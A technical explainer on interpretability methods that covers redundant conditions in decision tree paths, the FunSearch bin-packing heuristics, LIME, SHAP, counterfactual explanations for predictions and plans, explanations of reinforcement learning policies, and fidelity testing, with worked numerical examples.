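A decision tree might first check *x*₁ and return yes if it is true. Otherwise, it checks *x*₂ and returns yes if *x*₂ is true and no if it is false. If *x*₁ is false and *x*₂ is true, the log contains both facts. But the second fact is a sufficient reason on its own, because the answer is yes whenever *x*₂ is true. Giving both facts as reasons wrongly suggests that the answer might have been no if *x*₁ had been true.

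*On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) uses this tree as an example and points out that a textbook contains one with the same structure. The checkpoint tree has irrelevant conditions too. If a lone driver complies but there is another threat cue, the log includes his compliance, which could suggest that it counted against him, but the tree would have classed the vehicle as hostile either way. If a lone driver complies and there is no other threat cue, the tree clears the vehicle at the last exit. The irrelevant condition there is that he was alone, because the tree would also have cleared the vehicle if he had had passengers.

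In a fast-and-frugal tree with two classes, the writer can find these conditions without any calculation. Leave out every earlier question whose exit leads to the same class as the final decision, and the remaining facts on the path form a sufficient reason. The log should still contain all the answers, because someone looking for errors will need them. But the explanation can be shorter:

"The procedure classed the car as hostile because the driver was alone and the car matched an intelligence report. Whether the driver complied made no difference."

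A path in a decision tree can contain many more irrelevant conditions than relevant ones. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, prove this with a rule that gives the answer yes if at least one of *m* facts is true. A tree has to test the facts one at a time, and it stops at the first true one. If only the last fact is true, the path contains *m* conditions, but that one fact is sufficient for the answer. Reordering the tests does not help, since some fact always comes last. The proof covers every tree that reproduces the rule exactly, including the smallest.

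To find out how common the problem is in practice, Izza and colleagues trained trees on public datasets with two programs, ITI and a commercial tool from the company Interpretable AI. They limited the commercial tool to six questions per path.

| Result | ITI | Interpretable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of paths with an irrelevant condition | 46.9% | 32.1% |
| Average share of possible cases that follow such a path | 37.7% | 20.1% |
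| Highest share of possible cases for any dataset | 98% | 89% |

The figures for possible cases weight every combination of input values equally, so the share among real patients or customers could be quite different. Results also varied between datasets. The Interpretable AI tree for a dataset of handwritten digits had no irrelevant conditions. Deep trees did worst. One path in a tree about thyroid disease had 40 conditions, although five or six facts were sufficient. Even trees that other researchers had optimised to be small and accurate had irrelevant conditions on 55% to 75% of their paths.

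Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not in general count as interpretable, if that means giving succinct explanations. But a person can still follow a path by hand when some of its conditions are irrelevant. The harm comes from reading the path as a list of reasons, and a simple procedure can prevent it:

1. Start with all the facts on the path.
2. Set one fact aside and check whether the others still rule out every path to a different decision.
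3. If they do, leave that fact out for good. If they don't, put it back.
4. Repeat this for each of the other facts.

In the two-question tree, the only path to "no" requires both facts to be false. Without *x*₁, that path is still ruled out because *x*₂ is true, so *x*₁ can be dropped. Without *x*₂ as well, nothing rules the path out, so *x*₂ has to stay. The computation for one path is at most proportional to the size of the tree times the number of facts. On a laptop, Izza and colleagues averaged 0.06 seconds per tree for Interpretable AI trees and 0.29 seconds for ITI trees. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes the same test for other kinds of model, although each check can take much longer.

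The procedure finds a set from which no fact can be dropped, but a different set may contain fewer facts. Finding the smallest set is much harder. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) proves that the problem is NP-hard for decision trees, so no known method is fast on every large tree. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) shows that when a set only has to fix the decision with at least a given probability, finding the smallest set is still hard, and so is finding one from which no fact can be dropped. According to *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023), even a rough estimate of the smallest size is hard to compute.

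Sufficient reasons are harder to find for decision lists, which apply the first matching rule in an ordered list, than for trees. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) cites a proof that finding even one for a decision list is computationally hard. All these results describe how the work grows in the worst case. They hardly matter for a tree with three questions, where a path has at most seven combinations of facts to check.

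A case can also have many equally short reasons. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) constructs trees in which the number of shortest reasons grows exponentially with the number of questions. With 19 questions, a single case can have 512 shortest reasons, each containing ten facts. An explanation that gives only one should mention that there are others.

*Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) avoids irrelevant conditions by rewriting the whole tree as a set of rules. The two-question tree becomes "yes if *x*₁ is true", "yes if *x*₂ is true" and "no if both are false". The rules give the same answers as the tree, and none contains an unnecessary condition.

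*ReasonX* (2026) points out that sufficient reasons are not defined for incomplete cases, because different values of the missing facts may lead to different decisions. Suppose a report describes a lone driver with no other threat cues but omits whether he complied. The checkpoint tree could class the vehicle either way, so there is no decision to explain.

### Justification

MYCIN, a program from 1973, diagnosed infectious diseases and recommended treatments using a large set of if-then rules. When it asked for information, the doctor could type WHY to see its current goal and the rule that required the answer. If it concluded that an organism was pneumococcus, the doctor could type HOW to see the rules that had led to that conclusion.

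Both commands translated parts of the program's reasoning into English, so the explanations were faithful. But Lacave and Diez point out that users could not always follow how one rule led to the next, partly because the explanations mixed general knowledge with facts about the current case. They also note that long chains of rules rarely formed a coherent argument.

Clancey thought that MYCIN's rules left out too much. They mixed medical facts with a strategy for making a diagnosis, so MYCIN could show which rule it was using but not explain why it was pursuing that line of questioning. His successor system, NEOMYCIN, stored the strategy separately as rules about when to use other rules, and added a taxonomy of diseases and information about causes. As a result, it could explain its strategy as well as its chain of rules.

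Swartout had observed that the knowledge behind a rule does not appear in the code, so he tried generating the code from that knowledge. Lacave and Diez describe his system, XPLAIN, which he designed to improve the explanations of a program that advised on digitalis, a heart drug. XPLAIN started with causal facts about the subject and general principles for acting on them. An automatic programmer broke a general goal into increasingly specific ones until it reached basic operations, and saved the result as a tree. XPLAIN could justify an operation by tracing it back up the tree to the goal it served.

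This approach depends on having the reasons before the rule. If a computer finds a rule by trying many candidates and keeping the one that scores best, there are no reasons to record, and someone has to work out afterwards why the rule succeeds. Herrmann and Pallez expect a scientifically interesting idea to show why a method works, make sense without the code, and help people design methods for other situations. These are useful requirements for a justification too.

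### Two packing heuristics from a program search

In December 2023, Romera-Paredes and colleagues published FunSearch, which uses a language model to write and revise short programs and keeps the ones that perform best. They reported that the programs tend to be interpretable. Herrmann and Pallez examined this claim for two of FunSearch's bin-packing heuristics, c12 and c14. Both score every bin that has room for the next item and put the item in the highest-scoring bin.

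FunSearch developed c12 for bins with a capacity of 150 and items of 20 to 100 units, with every size equally likely. The score depends only on the gap, meaning the space that would be left in the bin:

| Gap | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 6 or 7 | 1 |
| 8 to 21 | Between 0.9 and 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

The BestFit example had three bins, with 52, 70 and 150 units free, and an item of 40. The item would leave gaps of 12, 30 and 110, which score 0.95, 0.99 and 0.99. Because c12 breaks ties in favour of the earlier bin, it puts the item in the second one, whereas BestFit chose the first. A log of these scores is short, and a reader can check it by hand. But it doesn't show why a gap of 30 should be better than a gap of 12 when a gap of 2 is better than both.

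The reason is that no item is smaller than 20, so a gap of 12 would stay empty, while a gap of 30 still has room for another item. A gap of 2 would also stay empty, but it wastes very little space. The code doesn't state this reason, and it includes some irrelevant detail. Six of the program's 11 branches deal with gaps of 8 to 21, but c12 never chooses a bin that would have such a gap, because an empty bin is always available and scores 0.99. It therefore makes no difference whether such a gap scores 0.9 or 0.98.

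Keeping space free helps only if enough items arrive to use it. If items of 40, 52 and 30 arrive in that order, c12 fills the first two bins exactly, while BestFit has to open the third. If the only items are a 40 followed by a 70, BestFit puts the 40 in the first bin and the 70 in the second. c12 puts the 40 in the second bin, so the 70 no longer fits there and has to go into the third.

Herrmann and Pallez tested c12 on 1,000 simulated sets of 500 items, and it needed 2.0% fewer bins than BestFit on average. But it did worse than BestFit with fewer than about 90 items, as expected if its advantage comes from saving space for later items. Herrmann and Pallez propose that the advantage depends on having many items and a lack of small ones.

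They also wrote a simpler version of c12. It uses BestFit among the bins that would have a gap of less than 7, and if there are none, it takes the first bin that would have a gap of more than 21. The two versions needed the same number of bins in 68.8% of the tests and never differed by more than one. The simpler version conveys the idea behind c12 but doesn't follow its exact steps. For example, if two bins would have gaps of 5 and 4, c12 gives them the same score and takes the earlier one, while the simpler version takes the tighter fit.

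c14 was much harder to understand. FunSearch developed it for bins with a capacity of 100 and items from a Weibull distribution, in this case one with few small items. For a bin with *b* units free and an item of size *s*, it first calculates

*f* = (*b* − 100)²/*s* + *b*²/*s*² + *b*²/*s*³

It then makes the score negative unless the item would fill the bin exactly. Finally, it subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin listed before it. The last operation means that the order of the list can change the decision. Suppose an item of 40 arrives when one bin has 45 units free, another has 80, and a third is empty:

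| Free space, in listed order | Scores before the subtraction | Final scores | c14's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 80, 100 | −76.9, −14.1, −6.4 | −76.9, 62.8, 7.7 | The bin with 80 units free |
| 80, 45, 100 | −14.1, −76.9, −6.4 | −14.1, −62.8, 70.5 | The empty bin |

Both rows have the same item and bins. Anyone can reproduce the arithmetic, so c14 passes a test of simulatability when there are only a few bins, but no explanation based on free space alone could account for the difference between the rows.

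Herrmann and Pallez could interpret c14's code up to the subtraction. Without the subtraction, c14 would use a bin that the item fills exactly and otherwise open a new one. To understand the complete program, they had to run experiments, as they would with a black box. They packed 50,000 items and compared each of c14's choices with that of WorstFit, which uses the bin with the most space. When both heuristics used a bin that already held something, they usually chose the same one. But c14 often opened a new bin where WorstFit would have left a gap of less than about 20.

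Herrmann and Pallez summarise c14's behaviour in three steps. If the item fills a bin exactly, c14 uses that bin. Otherwise it follows WorstFit, provided the remaining gap would be more than 20. If that is impossible, it opens a new bin. The threshold of 20 appears nowhere in the code, and the summary still differs noticeably from what c14 does. Herrmann and Pallez adopt a definition under which a method is interpretable if users can predict its results correctly and efficiently, and they conclude that c14 does not meet it.

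Evolution of Heuristics, a later system by Liu and colleagues, develops a verbal description along with each program. Herrmann and Pallez still found its heuristic for the same items largely hard to explain, even though it ignores the order of the bins.

They replaced these heuristics with a rule that has two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*:

1. If the item would leave a gap of at most *a* in some bin, put it in the bin with the tightest fit.
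2. Otherwise, consider only bins where the gap would be at least *b*, and choose among them with a standard rule such as FirstFit (the earliest bin) or WorstFit.
3. If there is no such bin, open a new one.

For the items that c12 was designed for, the best version used FirstFit with *a* = 5 and *b* = 24, and outperformed BestFit by 2.71% on average and c12 by 0.71%. For c14's items, WorstFit with *a* = 1 and *b* = 21 outperformed BestFit by 3.39% and c14 by 0.12%. Herrmann and Pallez picked the best values of *a* and *b* separately for each distribution, so the small leads over c12 and c14 are weak evidence that the rule is better. Still, the rule can be stated in three sentences and did at least as well as both.

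With this rule, an explanation for the item of 40 can include the justification:

"The item would leave 12 units free in the first bin. No item is smaller than 20, so that space would be wasted. The item would leave 30 units free in the second bin, enough for another item, so the rule placed it there."

The justification also shows when to stop using the rule. If small items become common, a gap of 12 is no longer a waste. If only a few items are expected, the reserved space may never fill up. Herrmann and Pallez calculate that the rule could then need up to *c*/(*c* − *b*) times the optimal number of bins, where *c* is the capacity. For bins of 150 units and *b* = 24, that is about 19% too many.

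FunSearch may have contributed to this simpler rule. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had already noticed that several of FunSearch's programs used the fullest bin only when the fit was very tight. Herrmann and Pallez acknowledge that knowing that a heuristic could beat BestFit may have helped them find their rule.

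## How to explain a learned model's recommendation after the fact

To explain a learned model's recommendation, an analyst changes the inputs and records what happens to the output. There are six steps:

1. Fix the question. Name the recommended action and the alternative the reader has in mind, as in "Why the coronary care unit rather than a regular bed?"
2. Fix the quantity to explain, which should usually be the difference in value between those two actions.
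3. Choose a method that answers the question.
4. Choose the comparison cases, such as all patients or only patients with chest pain.
5. Compute the explanation.
6. Report it along with the alternative, the method and the comparison cases.

### The quantity to explain

Many learned policies assign a value *Q*(*x*, *a*) to each action *a* available in case *x* and recommend the action with the highest value. The difference *D* = *Q*(*x*, *a*) − *Q*(*x*, *b*) is positive when the model ranks *a* above *b*.

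Explaining *Q*(*x*, *a*) alone can mislead. Suppose a patient's good general health adds 20 points to the value of either bed, while an ST-segment change adds 3 points to the value of coronary care only. An explanation of the value of coronary care would rank general health first, even though it doesn't affect the choice, because the 20 points cancel out in *D*.

The analyst also has to explain the values the system compares. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) describes a company that uses one model to predict whether a customer will buy and another to predict how much. The company multiplies the two predictions to get an expected profit, which it uses to decide who receives a promotion. The analyst should therefore explain the difference in expected profit, not the chance of a purchase.

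If a policy outputs only probabilities, the analyst can explain the difference between the probabilities of actions *a* and *b*. A reader comparing *a* with several alternatives needs a separate explanation for each, because a fact that favours *a* over *b* may not favour *a* over *c*.

| Method | Question it answers | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Which inputs does *D* respond to near this case? | A weighted sum of the inputs approximates *D* near the case |
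| Local surrogate tree | Which short rule matches the recommendations for similar cases? | A few thresholds capture the model's behaviour near the case |
| SHAP | How does the gap between this case's *D* and the average *D* divide among the inputs? | Averaging over comparison cases is a sensible way to treat an input as unknown |
| Counterfactual explanation | Which changes in the inputs would have led to the other action? | The changed case could occur |

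### LIME and local surrogate trees

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a simple model to the large one in the neighbourhood of a single case. The analyst generates cases *z*₁, …, *z*_N close to *x*, runs the model on each, and looks for the simple function *g* that minimises

Σ *w*ᵢ × (*g*(*z*ᵢ) − *D*(*z*ᵢ))² + Ω(*g*), with *w*ᵢ = exp(−*d*(*z*ᵢ, *x*)²/*ν*²)

Here *d* is the distance from the original case, and *ν* sets the size of the neighbourhood. With *ν* = 1, a case at distance 1 has a weight of 0.37 and a case at distance 2 has a weight of only 0.02. The term Ω rules out any *g* that uses more than a chosen number of inputs. The function *g* is usually linear, so its coefficients form the explanation:

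"For patients similar to this one, each extra millimetre of ST-segment change raises the advantage of coronary care by about 0.8 points."

A local slope does not show where the recommendation would change. If the advantage is now 3 points, extending the slope in a straight line brings it to zero after 3.75 millimetres, but the model may behave quite differently at that distance.

When the model's behaviour depends on thresholds, a short decision tree may fit better than a line. The analyst fits the tree to the model's recommendations for the same generated cases, which gives an explanation such as "for similar patients, the model recommends coronary care if the ST-segment change exceeds 1 millimetre". The analyst should also report the tree's fidelity on these cases.

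### SHAP

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) uses a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The players are the inputs, and the payoff is *D*. Write *D*(*C*) for the average difference when only the inputs in the set *C* are known. With *n* inputs, the attribution to input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|*C*|! (*n* − |*C*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*D*(*C* with *i*) − *D*(*C*)]

where the sum covers every set *C* that leaves out *i*. The formula imagines the inputs becoming known one at a time and averages the effect of input *i* over all possible orders.

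*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) sets out the properties that only this formula satisfies. The attributions add up to the whole change, inputs with equal effects get equal attributions, and an input that never has an effect gets zero. The formula is also linear, so the attributions for *D* equal those for *Q*(*x*, *a*) minus those for *Q*(*x*, *b*). An analyst can therefore compute one set of attributions for each action and subtract one set from another to answer a question about any pair of actions.

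For example, let *a* be coronary care and *b* a regular bed. Feature 1 is the patient's ST-segment change, and feature 2 is their young age.

| What the model knows | *D* | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0 | Neither |
| Feature 1 only | 2 | Coronary care |
| Feature 2 only | −1 | Regular bed |
| Both features | 3 | Coronary care |

The two features can be added in either order. Feature 1 raises *D* from 0 to 2 if it comes first and from −1 to 3 if it comes second, so its attribution is the average, (2 + 4)/2 = 3. Feature 2 lowers *D* from 0 to −1 if it comes first and raises it from 2 to 3 if it comes second, so its attribution is (−1 + 1)/2 = 0. The attributions add up to 3, the total change in *D*.

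Feature 2 scores zero although, known alone, it would reverse the recommendation. An input that never matters always scores zero, but a zero score does not prove that an input never matters. In this case, two opposite effects cancel out. A report that said "age played no part" would be wrong. A better one is:

For this patient, the model scores coronary care 3 points higher than a regular bed, whereas on average it scores them equally. The ST-segment change accounts for all 3 points. Age scores zero because its effect depends on the electrocardiogram. On its own, age shifts the difference 1 point towards a regular bed, but alongside an ST-segment change it shifts it 1 point towards coronary care, and the two effects cancel out.

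The starting point depends on the comparison cases. If the analyst had compared this patient only with chest-pain patients, and *D* averaged 2 among them, the scores would have had to account for only 1 point.

Beechey and colleagues describe two ways to handle an unknown input. The conditional approach fills it in from cases that match the known inputs, while the marginal approach fills it in from all cases. Suppose a model has two inputs, *X*₁ and *X*₂, that always have the same value, either 0 or 1 with equal frequency, and its output equals *X*₁. For a case where both are 1, the conditional approach gives each input a contribution of 0.25, because knowing either one is enough to determine the output. The marginal approach gives *X*₁ the full 0.5 and *X*₂ nothing, but it runs the model on combinations of inputs that never occur.

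For the hospital network that relied on the referring clinic instead of the electrocardiogram, the conditional approach would give the electrocardiogram some of the credit, since the two carry much of the same information. An auditor who wants to know which inputs the network uses should prefer the marginal approach and check how the network handles unusual combinations of inputs.

Calculating the scores exactly requires *D*(*C*) for every set of inputs. There are 8 sets for three inputs and more than a million for 20, so SHAP estimates the scores from a sample of the sets.

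### Counterfactual explanations

Attributions divide up a number, whereas the reader may want to know what would have changed the decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues illustrate the difference with a system that acts when a score reaches at least 1. The score is

*A*₁ + *A*₂ + 10*A*₁*A*₃ + 10*A*₂*A*₃

and all three features equal 1, so the score is 22. The Shapley values are 6 for *A*₁, 6 for *A*₂ and 10 for *A*₃. But the top-ranked feature cannot affect the decision. *A*₃ raises the score only if *A*₁ or *A*₂ is present, and in that case the score is already at least 1. Explaining the difference from the threshold would not help, because subtracting a constant leaves the attributions unchanged.

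The analyst could apply the Shapley formula to the decision itself, counting 1 for acting and 0 for not acting. *A*₃ then scores zero, and the other two features score ½ each. However, a system that acted only if *A*₁ and *A*₂ were both present would produce the same scores, even though removing either feature would change its decision. The original system's decision changes only if both are removed.

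Fernández-Loría and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a set of features with two properties. Replacing their values changes the decision, and replacing only some of them does not. For the original system, the explanation is *A*₁ and *A*₂ together. Their search works as follows:

1. Replace each feature in turn and record how far the score falls.
2. Continue from the combination with the lowest score, adding one feature at a time, until the decision changes.
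3. Remove any feature that the change did not need.
4. Resume the search to find other explanations.

In the example, the search starts with *A*₃ because replacing it cuts the score from 22 to 2. It goes on to replace all three features, which brings the score to 0. The third step then discards *A*₃.

For a question about two actions, the analyst should stop searching only when the model switches to the alternative the reader named. In the coronary care example, treating the ST-segment change as unknown leaves *D* at −1, so the recommendation switches to a regular bed. Treating age as unknown leaves *D* at 2, so the recommendation stays the same. The counterfactual explanation is therefore the ST-segment change alone, which is correct but omits what age would do on its own.

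The analyst needs to choose the replacement values as carefully as SHAP's comparison cases. A manager may be satisfied to hear that the system refused credit because an applicant's income was below average. But an applicant who wants to qualify needs a realistic target, which the analyst could take from similar applicants who received credit.

The shortest explanation may name something the reader can't change, such as the job candidate's age. Fernández-Loría and colleagues therefore let the analyst assign a penalty to each change, and their method searches for the changes that lower the score most per unit of penalty. If a system warns a man about his heart, an infinite penalty on changing sex might lead the search to return several changes in daily habits instead. Even then, the explanation describes only how the system responds to its inputs, and is not evidence that the new habits would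 prevent a heart attack.

### Plans with constraints

If an analyst explains each decision in a roster or delivery plan separately, the explanations may together describe a plan that nobody could carry out.

*Coherent Local Explanations for Mathematical Optimization* (Otto, Kurtz and Birbil, 2025) gives a small example. A planner maximises *x*₁ + *x*₂, subject to 4*x*₁ + 4.1*x*₂ ≤ 10, and wants to know how the plan depends on the coefficient 4.1, here called *k*. Separate linear fits give *x*₁ ≈ 0.11*k* and *x*₂ ≈ 0.59*k*. At *k* = 4.1, these fits give a plan that uses about 11.7 units of a resource limited to 10, exceeding the limit by 17%. They also smooth over a switch in the true plan, which puts everything into *x*₂ when *k* is below 4 and everything into *x*₁ when it is above 4.

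Otto and colleagues call a set of explanations coherent if it meets two conditions. The predicted total value must equal the value of the predicted plan, and the predicted plan must satisfy the constraints. Their method, CLEMO, samples problems close to the original, solves each one and weights them by distance, as LIME does. It then fits all the linear functions together by minimising

Σ *w*ᵢ × [squared prediction error + λ₁ × (predicted value − value of predicted plan)² + λ₂ × total constraint violation]

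The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how heavily the fit penalises incoherence. CLEMO treats the solver as a black box, so the solver could be a learned policy that outputs feasible plans, but someone has to write down the objective and the constraints.

The researchers compared CLEMO with separate fits on three problems, using 1,000 sampled problems for each explanation as their standard setting.

| Problem | Error in predicting the solver's output | Mismatch between predicted value and predicted plan | Constraint violation |
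|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path, one varying parameter | About the same | 94% lower | 61% lower |
| Knapsack (choosing items within a weight limit), 40 problems with 25 items | 10–12% higher | 58–67% lower | More than 99% lower |
| Vehicle routing, one problem with 16 clients and 4 vehicles | About the same | 5% lower | 3% lower |

The knapsack result is strong, with a modest loss of accuracy. Otto and colleagues also describe the routing explanation as significantly more coherent, but the violation fell by only 3% to 5% on one problem and remained large. Vehicle routing is the closest of the three problems to a real planning task, so CLEMO's value for such tasks is uncertain.

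In the knapsack experiment, surrogate trees with at most five levels predicted the solver's output more accurately than the linear fits did, but violated the constraints about four times as much. An explanation can therefore match each decision closely and still be incoherent as a whole.

Interactions between actions also affect the choice of *D*. Suppose a health service's plan for new clinics costs 100, and residents ask why their district has none. Adding a clinic there without changing the rest of the plan would raise the cost to 112. If the planner can also drop a clinic nearby, the cheapest plan that serves the district costs 104. The fair comparison is 104 against 100, because the extra 8 comes from keeping the other decisions fixed.

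An analyst can get such figures for an optimizer's recommendation by solving the problem again with the alternative forced in. *pyoptexplain* (Fellahi, 2026) presents software for this kind of question, which can also remove or loosen a constraint and compare the new plan with the old one. Solvers can also report shadow prices, which estimate how much the total would improve if a constraint were slightly looser. Fellahi warns that for the same problem, one solver may return an error, another a meaningless zero, and a third a value that differs from those of other solvers.

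Learned routing policies usually build a plan step by step, and a dispatcher may want to know whether a delivery window, a full vehicle or distance determined a particular step. *Constraint-Anchored Attribution* (Afifi, 2026) groups the inputs by the type of constraint they belong to. For each group, the method adds up how strongly the policy's choice responds to the inputs, then multiplies the sum by the average shadow price of those constraints. Without the shadow prices, a group can rank first merely because it contains many inputs.

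Afifi checked the top-ranked group against the inputs that had to change most to alter the policy's choice. On delivery routes with time windows, the version with shadow prices matched the check for 97% of choices, and the version without them for 75%. On a problem of choosing which customers to visit within a travel budget, the figures were 77% and 35%. On a machine-scheduling problem, both versions matched the check every time. However, the check favoured the same group for each problem in every setting Afifi tried, so a method that nearly always named that group would also do well. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether the method can distinguish a step driven by a delivery window from one driven by distance.

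### Counterfactuals for plans

A counterfactual about a plan has to describe a problem that could occur. When Afifi changed the inputs at random without checking them, only 19.3% of the resulting problems were valid. The others contained negative demand or delivery windows that closed before they opened. Afifi therefore rejects any change that fails a feasibility check. Afifi's search found a valid counterfactual for 344 of 384 routing choices but for only 59 of 384 scheduling choices, though counterfactuals may exist where the search found none.

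For plans from an optimizer, *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization* considers residents who ask why their district has no health facility. The answer might be that the plan would have included one if the district's population had been 10% higher. To find such an answer, the analyst specifies which plans count as favourable, such as all plans with a facility in the district. A weak counterfactual is a change in the problem's data that makes at least one favourable plan optimal, and the analyst looks for the smallest one.

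"Weak" here means that another plan without the facility may be equally good, so the model might still not open one. It is therefore safer to say "a facility in your district would have been among the best options" than "the model would have opened a facility in your district".

To check a proposed change, the analyst solves the changed problem twice, once as it stands and once with the favourable outcome required. If both plans have the same objective value, the change is a weak counterfactual. Finding the smallest change is much harder, because checking each candidate means solving a planning problem that may itself be difficult.

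The paper's heuristic speeds up the search by sampling many changes, checking each one, and fitting a decision tree that separates those that work from those that don't. It then calculates the closest change that the tree classifies as working and tries to move it even closer to the original data. The residents would never see the tree, which is used to guide the search.

The researchers compared the heuristic with an existing exact method on 159 knapsack problems with 10 to 40 items, allowing weights and the required total to vary by up to 5%. On the 125 problems where both methods found a counterfactual, the heuristic's median change was 37, 2.8% larger than the exact method's 36. The heuristic took a median of 21 seconds, compared with 989 for the exact method. The comparison slightly favours the heuristic because it could use fractional changes, while the exact method used whole numbers.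 On 13 other problems, only the exact method found a counterfactual, and on two, only the heuristic did.

A counterfactual that changes an input more than necessary makes the decision look harder to change than it was. The report should therefore say "a 10% increase would have been enough" rather than "a 10% increase was necessary", unless an exact method has proved that no smaller increase would have worked.

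### Policies that plan ahead

In reinforcement learning, *Q*(*x*, *a*) estimates the total reward if the system takes action *a* now and follows its own policy afterwards. An explanation of *D* relies on these values, so it assumes that later actions will also follow the policy. If a stock manager accepts today's order but intends to override tomorrow's, the values no longer apply.

Beechey and colleagues separate three things an analyst might explain about such a policy. Behaviour is the probability of choosing an action, the outcome is the average reward the policy actually earns, and a prediction is an estimate of that reward. The value difference *D* is a prediction, so if the policy's estimates are wrong, even a perfect attribution of *D* describes a mistaken estimate.

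Their example is a self-driving car that follows road signs showing a direction and a distance. At the first junction, the car follows the sign and turns right, but turning left would get it to the destination in the same distance. At the second, the sign points left, and a right turn would take the car off the map. The car loses 1 point for each move and gains 10 on arrival.

| Junction | Attribution of the chosen turn's probability | Attribution of the reward |
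|---|---|---|
| First | Direction 0.25, distance 0.25 | Direction 0, distance 0 |
| Second | Direction 0.25, distance 0.25 | Direction 2.5, distance 2.5 |

At the second junction, the car expects 9 points if it can read the sign and 4 if it turns at random, so distance and direction share credit for a gain of 5. At the first junction, the sign explains the turn but has no effect on the result. Distance gets as much credit as direction because Beechey and colleagues use the conditional approach, and either one is enough to identify the junction.

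*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) describes two ways to find out which inputs a treatment policy relies on overall. The first is to disconnect an input from the neural network and measure, for instance, how far the probability of survival falls in a model of the patient's progress. The second is to shuffle an input's values among the observations and count how often the chosen treatment changes. The two measures can give different results because a different treatment may work equally well.

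SHAP can also describe a policy as a whole. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that researchers usually calculate the scores for every state in one or more runs. An average over those states can hide an input that matters only in a rare emergency, so an explanation of a single recommendation should use the scores for that state.

Exact scores take even more computation for sequential policies, because each *D*(*C*) is an average over the situations the policy encounters. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to estimate the scores for all states at once. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 inputs and 53 states, the average squared error was below 0.01. Training also stabilized in versions with up to 36 inputs and at least 280 billion states, but nobody can calculate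 exact scores at that size to check the estimates against.

These explanation networks go out of date when the policy changes. Beechey and Şimşek trained a policy and its explanation network side by side. When they updated the explanation network only once or twice per policy update, its errors rose sharply while the policy was improving fastest. The errors stayed fairly low with ten or more updates. A company that retrains its policy every week therefore has to update the explanation network too.

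When a policy works from images, its explanation may again use terms the reader doesn't understand. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) compresses video-game frames into 16 numbers and calculates SHAP scores for those numbers. A reader cannot interpret a high score for "feature 7" until someone works out what feature 7 responds to. One of the paper's policies for Ms. Pac-Man chose the same action throughout the recorded games, and its scores were close to zero. These scores explain how an output differs from the average, so they cannot explain an action that never varies.

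Qian and colleagues also fitted surrogates to the states the policy visited over 1,000 games. Decision trees generally did better than linear or logistic regression. Sampling from visited states fits the surrogate to situations that occur, but gives little information about those the policy normally avoids.

All these methods explain a recommendation by the current inputs. A developer may instead want to know which training data led the policy to act as it does. *TREX* (2026) describes an approach that removes sequences of states and actions from the training data, trains smaller policies on the rest, and attributes any change in behaviour to the missing sequences. This could show, for example, that an inventory policy over-orders in December because of one unusual year in its training data.

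## How to test a post-hoc explanation

Unlike a log of a heuristic's steps, a post-hoc explanation can be short, clear and plausible but still wrong about the model. Analysts have five main tests, listed here from least to most demanding.

| Test | What it measures | What the analyst needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Whether a surrogate reproduces the model's recommendations | Stored cases and the model's outputs |
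| Stability | Whether the explanation changes when nothing important has changed | Repeated runs of the explanation method |
| Agreement | Whether different methods pick out the same inputs | At least one other method |
| Randomization | Whether the explanation depends on what the model has learned | Access to the model's weights, or the means to retrain it |
| Intervention | Whether changing the named inputs changes the recommendation | Realistic altered cases and a model to run them on |

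### Fidelity

To test a surrogate, run it and the model on cases that played no part in fitting it, and count how often they recommend the same action. For a policy, this count can mislead because some disagreements cost far more than others. Suppose the model's recommendations in 100 situations are worth 1,000 in total, and an analyst has fitted two surrogates:

| Surrogate | Situations where it differs | Cost of each difference | Agreement | Value lost |
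|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 40 | 95% | 200 of 1,000, or 20% |
| B | 20 | 1 | 80% | 20 of 1,000, or 2% |

Surrogate A agrees with the model more often, but anyone who followed it would lose ten times as much. Agreement can also be high just because one action is common. If a network sends 90 of 100 patients to a regular bed, a surrogate that always recommends a regular bed agrees with it 90% of the time but doesn't explain when the network chooses coronary care.

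When the surrogate and the original policy recommend different actions, the gap in value between those actions measures how much the disagreement matters. For a policy that plans ahead, it is safer to run the surrogate in a simulator and compare total rewards, because one different action can lead to situations the original policy would never have reached.

Value lost has a weakness too. Surrogate B recommends a different action from the model in 20 situations, and a person in one of them would get an explanation of a decision the model did not make. An analyst should therefore report both figures and check that the surrogate and the model agree on a case before using the surrogate to explain it.

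Neither figure shows that a surrogate is faithful. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that optimized surrogates for both fidelity and fairness. The surrogates matched the original model closely but looked fairer than it was. Comparing fidelity across groups can expose this, although some difference between groups is normal for any imperfect surrogate.

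Fidelity in LIME is usually measured by how closely the fitted line matches the model near the case. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a random forest to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band before the model received it. LIME's fit stayed almost constant even when its attributions changed, so a good fit did not guarantee a stable explanation.

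### Stability

The simplest stability test is to run the same method again on the same model and case. The scores from SHAP can change because SHAP usually estimates them from a sample of comparison cases.

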